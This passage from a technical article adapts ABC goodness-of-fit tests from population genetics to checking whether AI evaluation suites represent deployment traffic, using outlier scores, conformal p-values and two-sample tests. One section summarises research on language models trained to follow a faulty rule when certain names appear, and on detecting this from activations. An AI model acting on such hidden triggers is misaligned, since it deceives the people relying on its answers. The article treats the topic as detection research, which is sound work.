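2. Keep those nearest to y_obs, between 0.5% and 4% of them, and discard the rest. This is the "rejection" method of ABC, and it has nothing to do with rejecting a hypothesis.
3. Take the parameter values behind the surviving datasets and run the model again with each.
4. Split these new datasets into a reference half and a calibration half.
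5. Score y_new and the calibration datasets against the reference half, and compute the p-value as in the pre-inference test.

The third step matters because the surviving datasets were all selected because they resemble y_obs. Some resemble it only by chance, and a fresh run shows what their parameter values usually produce.

An example with invented distances shows how a model could pass the pre-inference test and fail the post-inference test. Suppose that no parameter value brings the model within 8 units of the real data, and that this gap is at right angles to the differences among the simulated datasets. Datasets simulated from a broad prior lie about 10 units from their neighbours, so the real data lie about √(10² + 8²) = 12.8 units from theirs. The LOF of the real data is then about 1.3, which may well be unremarkable. Datasets simulated near the best-fitting parameter values lie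 only 2 units apart. The real data are now √(2² + 8²) = 8.2 units from their neighbours, and their LOF is about 4.1.

The post-inference test is calibrated only approximately. Even an exact posterior has some width, so the calibration datasets come from a range of parameter values while y_new comes from one. This mismatch shrinks as the data grow. A worse problem is that the posterior is an approximation, since the nearest 1% of simulations can include parameter values some way from θ*. Statisticians often try to correct this by using regression to estimate how the parameters vary with the summary statistics, then shifting each surviving parameter value to where it would probably have been if its dataset had matched y_obs exactly. Le Mailloux and colleagues tried two such corrections, local linear regression and ridge regression, which limits the size of the adjustments when there are many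 statistics.

### Power and false alarms in simulated data

To measure power, Le Mailloux and colleagues tested one model on data that they had simulated from another. The model under test was therefore always wrong, and the share of rejections at the 5% level was the power. They did this in three settings:

| Setting | Model under test | Model that produced the data | Parameters | Statistics | Pre-inference power with LOF |
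|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace–Gaussian | 350 values from a Laplace distribution | 350 values from a Gaussian distribution | 2 | 20 | Near or above 0.9 |
| Dep-Indep | Three populations each split off from the same ancestral one | Each population split off from the one before it | 7 | 130 | Near or above 0.9 |
| Human-like | African Americans have part of their ancestry from the European line | They have it from the East Asian line | 17 | 130 | About 0.65 |

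In the two simpler settings, a few hundred simulations were enough for this power. The Laplace–Gaussian result is much better than the 6.5% that Lemaire and colleagues found for rejecting the Laplace distribution, but LOF accounts for only part of the improvement, because the new setting also used samples of 350 values rather than 50 and described each sample with 20 statistics instead of four.

The human-like setting allows a fairer comparison of the two scores because everything else is equal. The kNN distance had a power of only about 0.3, so it passed the wrong model about 70% of the time, while LOF passed it about 35% of the time. Each estimate rests on 500 test datasets and has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Le Mailloux and colleagues used the distance to the single nearest neighbour because it generally gave higher power than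 any other k up to 20, so their choice of k did not put the older score at a disadvantage. They also found that max-LOF came close to the best power that any single k achieved, so users do not have to choose one.

The post-inference test had a power above 0.8 in all three settings, including the human-like one. Doubling the number of simulations or changing the share kept made little difference. In the human-like setting, LOF no longer had an advantage, and the two scores had about the same power. This may be because the datasets near the best-fitting parameter values are more evenly spaced, in which case dividing by the local spacing changes little.

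These figures mean less if a test also rejects correct models too often, so Le Mailloux and colleagues ran both tests on data from the model being tested. The pre-inference test behaved as the theory predicts. The post-inference test's false alarm rate depended on how they approximated the posterior. The plain rejection method with LOF gave roughly the right rate. Local linear regression worked in the Laplace–Gaussian setting, and ridge regression seemed necessary in the Dep-Indep setting, but neither correction gave well-calibrated p-values in the human-like setting. They suggest that newer machine-learning methods for estimating the posterior might do better, but they did not test any.

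They tested a more computationally intensive form of the pre-inference test, which Lemaire and colleagues had also developed. It keeps the same null hypothesis but draws neighbours only from fresh simulations around the observed data. It needed 10 to 200 times as many simulations and gained almost no power. They advise running the less intensive pre-inference test first and spending any remaining computing time on the post-inference test.

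All the power figures come from three pairs of models, and a test's power against one wrong model is a poor guide to its power against another. Le Mailloux and colleagues have released their code and an R package, abcgof, so other groups could try more pairs. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and there is no sign yet of a journal version or an independent replication.

### Six histories of four human populations

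Le Mailloux and colleagues then applied both tests to real DNA from the public 1000 Genomes Project. They used 30 people from each of four populations: Yoruba people in Nigeria, Han Chinese people, British people, and Americans of African ancestry in the southwestern United States. They chose two random subsets of 12,000 SNPs from a set of 51,250, one to serve as y_obs and the other as y_new. In models like these, sites far apart on the genome have largely separate family trees, so different sites in the same people can stand in for a second dataset.

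They compared six scenarios, which differed in whether the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians left Africa in one migration or two, and in whether the African American population had mixed with people of European descent, people of East Asian descent, or neither.

| Scenario | Migrations out of Africa | Source of mixing | Pre-inference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | None | Rejected |
| 2 | One | European | Not rejected |
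| 3 | One | East Asian | Not rejected |
| 4 | Two | None | Rejected |
| 5 | Two | European | Rejected |
| 6 | Two | East Asian | Rejected |

About 1,000 simulations per scenario were enough for this result. With 500, scenario 5 was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 for LOF and 0.06 for the kNN distance. Testing six scenarios raises the chance of a false alarm, but the same four scenarios failed after a standard correction for multiple testing. The kNN distance tended to give larger p-values than LOF, as expected from its lower power in the simulations.

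To choose between scenarios 2 and 3, Le Mailloux and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 10,000 datasets simulated under each. The forest selected scenario 2 with a posterior probability of 1.000 on one subset of the SNPs and 0.999 on the other.

Scenario 2 then failed the post-inference test. With the rejection method and 100,000 simulations, the p-value and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval were below 5% for both scores. With 50,000 simulations, the evidence was a little weaker because the interval for LOF extended above 5%, but it stayed below 10%.

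The regression methods gave higher p-values, which changed a good deal with the settings and mostly did not count against scenario 2. With local linear regression, 100,000 simulations and the strictest selection, the p-value was 0.056 for LOF (interval 0.004 to 0.216) and 0.072 for the kNN distance (interval 0.036 to 0.104). Le Mailloux and colleagues trusted the rejection method more because it was better calibrated in the human-like simulations. That is a good reason, but an analyst who had used only regression might well have kept scenario 2.

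There are also non-statistical reasons to think scenario 2 is wrong. Le Mailloux and colleagues note that it leaves out mixing with Neanderthals and Denisovans, repeated waves of migration into Europe, and migrations back into Africa, and they call its failure unsurprising.

This failure is consistent with a posterior probability of 1.000, because the random forest compared scenario 2 only with scenario 3. Scenario 2 can be far better than scenario 3 and still fit the data badly.

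So neither of the scenarios that survived the pre-inference test was right. Scenario 2 omits important events, and scenario 3 has African Americans mixing with the wrong population. Le Mailloux and colleagues attribute the difficulty of telling the two apart to the small genetic differences between Europeans and East Asians. The pre-inference test was still useful for pruning the list of models, which is the purpose they give for it. It removed four implausible scenarios with about 6,000 simulations in total, while the post-inference test needed about 100,000 for a single scenario.

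### How a wrong model survives

A wrong model can pass because the data are too limited to rule it out. Lemaire and colleagues applied their test to short DNA sequences from ten people in each of three populations and summarized the sequences with three statistics. For the African sample, three models passed: constant population size (p = 0.21), a sharp decline (p = 0.17) and an expansion (p = 0.55). These are competing accounts of the same population's past, so passing did not show that a model was true. The European sample was more informative because the test rejected both constant size (p = 0.02) and expansion (p < 0.01), leaving only the decline (p = 0.60).

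The choice of summary statistics can also hide a mismatch between the model and real data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025), which deals with the same problem in astronomy, explains that real data may be unlike anything the model can produce and still fall among the simulated datasets once they are reduced to a few statistics. A test given only those statistics cannot detect the difference, however many simulations it uses.

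Lemaire and colleagues ran into this with DNA from 139 butterflies. They tested the two models of mixing on 16 statistics, using a million simulations of each model. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed no serious problem with either model, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected both, with p-values below 0.0001. They traced the failure to average genetic diversity, which was higher in three of the four real populations than in any simulation. They then replaced this statistic in all four populations with average diversity at only the sites that vary within each population. Both models now passed, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.28, although the models were unchanged and still could not reproduce the original diversity figures.

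## Adapting the two tests to prompts and deployment logs

To run Le Mailloux and colleagues' tests on an evaluation suite, a company needs a counterpart for each part of the original.

| In population genetics | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The model, a simulator that produces datasets on demand | The deployment, known only through logs of past traffic |
| The observed dataset | The suite or, in a looser version, a single prompt |
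| 130 summary statistics | The embedding of a prompt, or a summary of a batch of prompts |
| A parameter value, θ | A user group or a product |
| The prior, π | Each group's share of the traffic |
| The prior predictive distribution, p | The deployment distribution, P |
| Two halves of the simulations | A reference sample and a calibration sample from the logs |
| Two sets of SNPs, y_obs and y_new | Two halves of the suite |

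Some of these pairs match closely. If group g sends a share w_g of the traffic and its prompts follow the distribution P_g, then P = Σ w_g P_g, which is the same kind of average as the integral that defines p.

Deployment logs have no good counterpart to the simulator. A geneticist can rerun the simulator at any parameter value, but a company cannot get more messages from a small group on demand. The company could have a language model write imitation traffic, but it would then be comparing the suite with that imitation instead of with real traffic.

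No published study appears to apply LOF to an evaluation suite, so the checks below are new, though most of their parts already exist. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) applies LOF with 20 neighbours to text embeddings to find rare opinions in public consultations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) uses the kNN distance with k = 3 as a baseline for detecting off-topic queries. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tests whether each incoming prompt comes from a distribution of safe prompts, and *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes malicious prompts as outliers among benign ones. The last three papers concern prompts from users, whereas a check of a suite concerns prompts the developer chose. Kaur compares suites with traffic, but uses average similarity rather than an outlier test.

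### Checking prompts one at a time

The item-level check treats each prompt in the suite as one point and scores it against individual deployment prompts:

1. Embed every suite prompt and every logged prompt with the same model.
2. Split the logged prompts at random into a reference sample and a calibration sample of n prompts.
3. Compute the max-LOF of each calibration prompt against the reference sample.
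4. Compute the max-LOF of each suite prompt x against the same reference sample, and convert it to a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

5. Correct the p-values for the number of prompts tested, and flag the prompts that remain significant. The suite passes if there are none.

The formula in step 4 gives a conformal p-value, which ranks a new score among the scores of held-out data. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out how to use such p-values to test many points. Their method accepts any outlier score, and LOF is one of the three they tried.

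Le Mailloux and colleagues use a formula without the two 1s. This makes little difference when testing a single dataset, but it matters a great deal with hundreds of prompts, because a prompt that outscores the whole calibration sample would get a p-value of exactly 0, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. Suppose n is 999 and all 500 prompts in the suite are ordinary. Each of the 1,499 prompts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that a suite prompt has it, and that the suite therefore fails, is 500/1,499, or 33%.

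With the 1s in place, an ordinary prompt gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if x is ordinary traffic, x and the calibration prompts could trade places in any order without changing their joint probability. The simulated datasets in the original test are exchangeable because they are independent draws from one distribution, but logged prompts may fail the condition in at least two ways:

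- **Conversations.** If messages from one conversation end up in both samples, the calibration prompts have unusually close neighbours and tend to score low. Suite prompts have no such neighbours, so even ordinary ones look strange. The company can prevent this by assigning each user to one sample only and keeping one message per user.
- **Dates.** If a bank launches a new card in October, test prompts about the card will look strange beside logs from the spring, even if customers now ask about it every day.

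### Correcting for hundreds of tests

If 500 ordinary prompts are each tested at the 5% level, about 25 will be flagged. The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the chosen level. It then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

This caps at α the expected share of flagged prompts that are ordinary, called the false discovery rate. When every prompt in a suite is ordinary, any flag is false, so with α = 0.05 the procedure flags at least one prompt in at most 5% of such suites.

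The procedure needs a large calibration sample. To flag a single prompt out of 500, it needs a p-value of at most 0.05/500, or 0.0001. With n calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the company needs at least 9,999 of them, in addition to its reference sample. With fewer, the procedure can flag prompts only in groups. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) gives the minimum group size as m/((n + 1)α), rounded up, where m is the number of prompts tested and α is the significance level, here 0.05.

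| Calibration prompts | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest prompts the procedure can flag, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 499 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

With 999 calibration prompts, for example, nine messages in Morse code could all score higher than every calibration prompt and still not be flagged. The procedure would flag them only if a tenth prompt also did so.

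Deng and Fu study getting around this limit by replacing each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. A lone Morse code message would then get a p-value between 0 and 0.001, and the procedure would flag it about one time in ten. Running the check again with new random numbers could reverse the result. Deng and Fu prove that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest-scoring prompts can cause too many false alarms. They conclude that randomization does not generally make up for a small calibration sample.

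The p-values also aren't independent, because they all depend on the same calibration sample. If that sample contains few high scores, every suite prompt looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, provided the ordinary prompts in the suite are independent of one another. A suite made by filling in 20 templates would not meet this condition.

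Fisher's method, a common way to combine many p-values into a single test by adding up their logarithms, gives too many false alarms when the p-values all use the same calibration sample. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test points as calibration points, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 20.5% of the time. For 500 test prompts and 999 calibration prompts, their formula gives a false alarm rate of about 9%. They also derive a corrected version of the method.

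Even the valid guarantees are averages over all the calibration samples a company might have drawn, and a company usually has just one. According to a result that Bates and colleagues cite, a test at the 5% level with 999 calibration prompts has an actual false alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration samples. At the 1% level, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%, which is much wider in relative terms. An unlucky sample would affect every suite the company checked with it.

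Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising the p-values enough to make them valid for, say, 90% of calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration points, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the test loses some power. The false discovery rate is also an average, so *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the proportion of false flags in the results actually obtained.

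### Checking the suite as a whole

Combining points can reveal differences too weak to detect in any single point. In credit card data, Bates and colleagues detected 68% of the outliers when they tested transactions one by one at a false discovery rate of 20%. When they tested batches of ten at a stricter rate of 10%, they detected 98% of the batches that contained outliers. However, the batch test does not identify which transactions are the outliers.

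The suite-level check treats the whole suite as a single point. This is closer to the original test, where one point stands for thousands of SNPs. For a suite of 500 prompts, the steps are:

1. Choose statistics that describe a batch of prompts, such as its average embedding, the share of prompts on each topic and the median length. Put them on a common scale so that no single statistic dominates the distances.
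2. Draw separate random batches of 500 prompts from the logs and compute the statistics for each batch.
3. Use half of the batches as the reference sample and half as the calibration sample.
4. Compute the max-LOF of the suite and of each calibration batch against the reference batches, and find the suite's p-value with the same formula as before.

The null hypothesis is now that the suite is a random sample of 500 prompts from the traffic. At the bank where 5% of messages are fraud reports, about 95% of such samples would contain between 3% and 7% fraud reports. A suite with equal numbers of account questions, card disputes and fraud reports would contain 33% fraud reports, far outside that range, even if each prompt were ordinary.

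This check avoids the correction for multiple tests, but it needs far more data. A thousand separate batches of 500 require 500,000 logged prompts. Half of the batches go to calibration, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, and a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.01.

Using smaller batches, or drawing overlapping batches from a smaller log, reduces the data needed but distorts the result. Averages over 100 prompts vary more than twice as much as averages over 500, so an unrepresentative suite could look normal among the smaller batches. Overlapping batches from a smaller log resemble one another more than they resemble a fresh sample. If a company draws batches of 500 from only 5,000 logged prompts and summarises them by averages, a representative suite will typically lie about 11% farther from the centre of the log than the batches do. If the test uses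 many statistics, that could be enough to make the suite fail.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) shows how developers match a suite to their logs. Its benchmark is a sample of about 100,000 monthly queries to a company's language-model platform, enough for 200 separate batches of 500. The paper measures representativeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, for four features: the model queried, the length of the prompt, the service that sent the prompt and the type of task.

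A distance like this is hard to interpret without knowing how far random batches of the same size fall from the full log, which the suite-level check would measure. The check might also reject some suites that their developers consider improvements. Much of the platform's traffic consists of templated requests, so random sampling preserved the mix of services but filled the benchmark with near-copies. Choosing prompts purely for diversity distorted that mix.

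### Testing the suite against its best-matching group

The post-inference test examines a model only at its best-fitting parameter value. If user groups take the place of parameter values, the corresponding null hypothesis is that Q equals P_g for some group g. A bank's groups might be retail customers, small businesses and branch staff. The test has three steps:

1. Split the suite at random into two halves.
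2. Use the first half to find the best-matching group. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of logged prompts from each group, then pick the group to which it gives the highest average log-probability. With a good classifier, this approximates the original rule of minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Test the second half against that group's traffic with the item-level or suite-level check, using logs that played no part in training the classifier.

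The split keeps the company from using the same prompts both to choose a group and to judge the match. It works only if the halves are independent, so prompts made from the same template should stay in the same half.

The geneticist's final comparison uses fresh simulations. If a company chooses a whole group of logged messages, the group's other messages take the place of those simulations. Keeping only the logged prompts nearest to the first half of the suite would follow the genetic procedure more literally, but a company cannot rerun a logged prompt, so it would be testing the second half against prompts it had picked for resembling the first half.

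Those messages may be scarce. If branch staff send 5% of 500,000 logged prompts, that gives 25,000 prompts, or 100 separate batches of 250. This is enough for a rough suite-level check of half of a 500-prompt suite.

A pass supports only the claim that the suite is typical of some group. Suppose the suite matches the prompts of branch staff, and the assistant fails on 0.5% of their prompts and 3% of everyone else's. The failure rate on the suite will then be about 0.5%, while the rate across all traffic is about 2.9%. Dividing users into more groups makes a pass easier, because the suite has more chances to resemble one of them.

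The test can also reject a suite that represents the traffic. In genetics, a correct model has one true parameter value, but deployment traffic is a mixture of groups, so a suite with the right mixture may not resemble any single group. To allow for this, the company could use the first half of the suite to estimate each group's share, draw logged prompts in those proportions, and test the second half against them. A pass would then mean the suite is typical of some mix of groups, and the company could compare the estimated shares with the real ones. If the company already knows which group the suite is for, it can skip the selection and run the pre-inference test on that group's logs.

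### Checks that run after the model has answered

In the machine-learning sense, a "post-inference" check would take place after the evaluated model has run, so it would differ from Le Mailloux and colleagues' test. The company would run the assistant on both the suite and the logged prompts, then apply the item-level check to the assistant's outputs or internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt) instead of to embeddings.

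*SConU* (2025) uses outputs in this way, but to decide when a system should decline to answer. It converts a model's uncertainty about each question to a conformal p-value and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and the system declines if the p-value is too low. Outputs are a poor guide to whether prompts are representative, because very different prompts can lead to the same output. For example, a model may refuse a Morse code message and a common but forbidden request in nearly the same words.

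Activations retain more information about the prompt, and LOF has had some success with them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then used LOF, with activations from easy, correctly answered questions as the reference sample, to look for the faulty rule on harder questions.

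They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. LOF averaged 0.846 for Mistral 7B and 0.762 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average after allowing for the spread in each direction, scored 0.816 and 0.741.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the task mattered much more than the choice of score. LOF detected the faulty rule perfectly in Llama's addition problems. But on a sentiment task, the detectors for Llama averaged only 0.528, even though the model had learned to follow the rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

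*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations, to detect requests outside a service's purpose. One of its tests uses Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 intents, with 38 treated as in scope and 39 as out of scope. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.67, and at the threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-scope queries, it also rejected 83% of the valid ones. A linear classifier trained on a chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.96 and rejected 18%. But the classifier learned from examples of out-of-scope queries, and a company checking a suite doesn't know in advance what an unrepresentative prompt looks like.

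Li and colleagues also combine the results for individual prompts into a verdict on a whole stream, and the same calculation could apply to a suite. They start with a score of 1, which rises with each rejected prompt and falls a little with each accepted one. For example, if the filter should reject 5% of ordinary prompts and the company wants to detect a rejection rate of 20%, each rejection multiplies the score by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. At the 5% significance level, the test declares a difference when the score reaches 20, so three rejections in a row at the start would be enough. However, if an unlucky calibration sample makes the filter reject more than 5% of ordinary traffic, the score may reach 20 without any real difference.

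Older checks of this kind compare a model's activations with its training data. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) describes one called SelfChecker, which estimates how densely the training examples fill the region around a new input's activations. It uses this estimate to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. A model may well answer an unusual prompt correctly and a typical one incorrectly, so that prediction does not establish whether the prompt is typical of deployment.

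### What existing tools offer

DataEval is a software library for checking machine-learning data. Its *Distribution Shift* makes a similar distinction between "out-of-distribution" detectors, which score individual samples, and "drift" detectors, which test whether a batch matches a reference dataset. It does not describe LOF. The reference is normally the model's training data, but a company could use deployment traffic as the reference and its evaluation suite as the new data.

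For single items, the library offers the kNN distance. The example in DataEval's *Out of distribution data* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of distances within the reference data. This is simple, but it doesn't correct for multiple tests, so it would flag about 25 of 500 ordinary prompts.

For batches, DataEval can compare all the suite's kNN distances with those of the reference data in a Mann–Whitney test, which detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another. This would need far fewer logs than the suite-level check, which requires hundreds of batches. It would probably miss 20 Morse code messages among 500 prompts, since so few would hardly change the overall ranking. The documentation warns that a batch can pass while containing a handful of real anomalies, and recommends using both kinds of detector.

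DataEval also offers two-sample tests. One trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and an AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, transforms the data in a way that can preserve any difference between the two distributions, then compares the datasets' average positions. The test repeatedly shuffles the two datasets together and splits them again to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

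With enough data, these tests will detect differences too small to matter. One of the library's other detectors therefore treats any batch of more than 75 samples as if it had 75, so it responds only to shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

The closest existing tool to the proposed check comes from LatticeFlow, which sells an AI evaluation platform. LatticeFlow's *Data Representativeness* also compares local densities, but it scores each production sample against the dataset rather than the dataset against production. The score is the density of dataset samples around the production sample divided by the density of production samples there, capped at 1. The tool averages these scores over all production samples.

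In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the dataset has 2 samples per unit of volume around a complaint about being charged twice, while production has 6.5, so the complaint scores 0.31. A question about moving a subscription to another country scores 0, because the nearest prompt in the dataset is 0.41 away and the tool counts only prompts within 0.15.

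## Missing and over-represented inputs that an outlier test cannot see

The item-level check passes a test prompt if deployment traffic contains similar prompts. It does not check whether the suite covers the prompts in that traffic, so a suite can leave out much of what users do and still pass.

Suppose an assistant receives three kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
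|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Writing | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Medical | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| All traffic | 100% | 3.1% | |

The company tests the assistant on 500 ordinary coding prompts and measures a failure rate of 1%, less than a third of the true rate. The suite contains no requests of the kind that causes almost two-thirds of the failures.

Each of those 500 prompts is surrounded by coding prompts from the traffic at the usual spacing, so its LOF is about 1. If the three kinds have similar spreads of LOF scores, the suite's p-values look like those of a representative suite, and the check raises no more flags than expected by chance.

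The result would hardly change if coding prompts tended to score higher than the rest. The 5% cut-off is set so that only 5% of all traffic scores above it. Even if every one of those high scorers were a coding prompt, they would make up 5/70, or 7.1%, of coding prompts, which is about 36 out of 500 instead of 25. In general, if a kind of prompt makes up a share w of the traffic, at most α/w of its prompts can exceed the cut-off at level α. For medical prompts, with w = 0.1, that limit is 50%. So the share of prompts the check can flag is smallest for a suite that repeats the most common kind of request, and largest for prompts of the kind this suite lacks.

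### The trace that kNN distance leaves

The kNN distance may reveal that the coding suite is unrepresentative. Suppose coding prompts are so tightly packed that each has a smaller kNN distance than any writing or medical prompt. A coding prompt then always scores among the lowest 70% of the calibration sample, so its p-value lies between 0.3 and 1. The check flags only small p-values, so it still flags nothing. But a representative suite of 500 prompts would have about 150 p-values below 0.3, and this one has none. Its average p-value is 0.65 instead of 0.5, which is more than nine standard errors too high with 999 calibration prompts. A company would see the problem immediately if it plotted all its p-values.

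With LOF, this trace can disappear. If the three kinds of prompt differ only in how tightly they are packed, their LOF scores have the same distribution, and the coding prompts' p-values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real kinds of prompt also differ in shape, so LOF's p-values might shift somewhat too, but a company has no reason to count on that.

A company can't rely on the kNN distance either. Suppose medical prompts are the most spread out, so that their p-values lie between 0 and 0.1, and the suite is 75% coding and 25% medical. The average p-value is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as for a representative suite, although the suite gives a failure rate of 5.75%. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, would find no difference. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) found the same weakness when they used several tests to distinguish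 a Gaussian distribution from Student's t, which has heavier tails but the same average rank. The Mann–Whitney test did worst. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, would detect that the suite has no p-values between 0.1 and 0.3, where the writing prompts should be. But it would also miss a swap between two equally dense kinds of prompts.

### Scoring the traffic against the suite

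To detect missing inputs, the company can reverse the roles, drawing the reference and calibration samples from the suite and scoring deployment prompts against them. A medical prompt scored against the coding suite has a high LOF because it lies far from its nearest neighbours, which lie close to one another. In a sample of 500 deployment prompts, about 150 concern writing or medicine. If they all score higher than the calibration prompts, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags them, and someone can read them to see what the suite lacks.

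The smallest gap this procedure can find depends on the size of the suite. Half of a 500-prompt suite gives 250 calibration prompts. By Deng and Fu's formula, the procedure can then flag prompts in a sample of 500 deployment prompts only in groups of at least 40, or 8%. Scoring more deployment prompts does not help, because the minimum group size grows in proportion. The suite could therefore lack a kind of request that makes up 5% of traffic without the procedure flagging anything. A suite of 2,000 prompts would lower the limit to 2%.

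*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) compares test and reference images in both directions to screen for AI-generated images. Its "precision" records whether a test image falls within the neighbourhood of any reference image, much as the item-level check does. Its "recall" counts the reference images that fall within the test image's own neighbourhood, so if a set of test images reaches only part of the reference data, the rest goes uncounted. To learn what values to expect when both sets come from the same source, the paper sets aside a third of the reference data and treats it as a test set. A company could do the same by replacing the suite with a random batch of traffic of the same size.

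The reversed test detects gaps but not wrong proportions. For example, a suite of 2,000 prompts could be 92% coding, 5% writing and 3% medical. Its reference half then contains about 30 medical prompts, enough to give a medical prompt from the traffic 20 ordinary neighbours and an LOF of about 1. The suite passes in both directions but gives a failure rate of 1.6%, about half the true rate. A suite split equally among the three kinds also passes in both directions, and gives 7.7%.

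LOF misses this because it compares densities only within the suite. LatticeFlow's score keeps the proportions, because it divides the suite's density by that of the traffic, with a cap of 1. If the density estimates are accurate and the two samples carry equal weight, the average of this score over the traffic is

Σ P(g) × min{ 1, Q(g)/P(g) } = Σ min{ P(g), Q(g) },

where g runs over the kinds of prompt. That sum is one minus the total variation distance between P and Q. The coding suite scores 0.7 and the equal split scores 0.63, so both fall well short of 1. The difficulty is in the condition, since estimating densities from a few hundred texts is hard.

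### What the suite-level check records

The suite-level check, which treats the whole suite as one point among batches of traffic, can detect wrong proportions if its summary statistics include them. If the statistics include topic shares, the check easily catches the coding suite, because the suite has no medical prompts and random batches of 500 prompts contain 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If the statistics were only the median length and the share of prompts in English, the same suite might well pass. Lemaire and colleagues' butterfly models passed in the same way after a different measure of diversity replaced the one that had exposed them.

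A change in the mix of prompts usually moves the average embedding. If each kind of prompt clusters around its own centre, the average for a batch that is 70% coding, 20% writing and 10% medical is roughly 0.7 times the coding centre plus 0.2 times the writing centre plus 0.1 times the medical centre. But different mixes can have the same average. Suppose three kinds of prompt sit at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the traffic. A suite with half its prompts at −1 and half at 1 has the same average, 0, but none of the most common kind. Comparing variances as well would reveal the difference, because the variance is 0.5 for the traffic and 1 for the suite.

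A suite can match the share of each topic in deployment and still misrepresent the questions within a topic. Suppose half of the medical traffic is questions about doses, which the assistant gets wrong 38% of the time, and the other half is general questions, which it gets wrong 2% of the time. A suite with 70% coding, 20% writing and 10% medical questions, all of them general, matches every topic share and gives a failure rate of 1.3%. Any list of statistics to match leaves something out, and the company has to guess beforehand which omissions are harmless.

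### Tests that compare two samples directly

Two-sample tests test the null hypothesis that P = Q, the strictest form of representativeness. People who monitor deployed models often use them alongside outlier detection. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, trained a classifier on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then added images of the tenth to its input. They ran two-sample tests on the classifier's confidence scores to detect the change, and separately used outlier methods to pick out suspicious images for a person to inspect.

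**Nearest-neighbour tests**, which Mark Schilling and Norbert Henze developed in the 1980s, are the most similar to LOF in construction. The company pools the suite with an equal number of deployment prompts, finds each prompt's k nearest neighbours in the pool, and counts how many come from the same sample as the prompt. If P = Q, the sample labels are effectively random, so about half the neighbours match.

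In the example, the pool contains 500 coding prompts from the suite and 350 coding, 100 writing and 50 medical prompts from the traffic. If the three kinds are well separated, the expected matches are:

- 59% for a coding prompt from the suite, since the suite supplies 500 of the 850 coding prompts in the pool
- 41% for a coding prompt from the traffic
- 100% for a writing or medical prompt, since the suite has none.

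The overall average is 58.8%. With k = 5, the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is at most about one percentage point, so this is very strong evidence that the samples differ. The equal split among the three kinds, which passed the item-level check in both directions, also fails this test, at about 57%. The test detects these differences because it pools the samples and counts which one each prompt's neighbours came from, while LOF uses only how far away the neighbours are.

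**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)**, from Gretton and colleagues' 2012 paper, compares similarities within each sample with similarities across the two. It needs a kernel, κ, which is a function that gives a high value to similar pairs of prompts and a low value to dissimilar ones. If x and x′ are deployment prompts and y and y′ are suite prompts, then

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)].

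When P = Q, pairs across the samples are on average as similar as pairs within them, so the terms cancel. As a crude example, let the kernel κ be 1 for two prompts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two deployment prompts match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, two prompts from the coding suite always match, and a prompt from each matches with probability 0.7. So MMD² = 0.54 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.14. Two samples of 500 from the same traffic would give an average of about 0.002 by chance.

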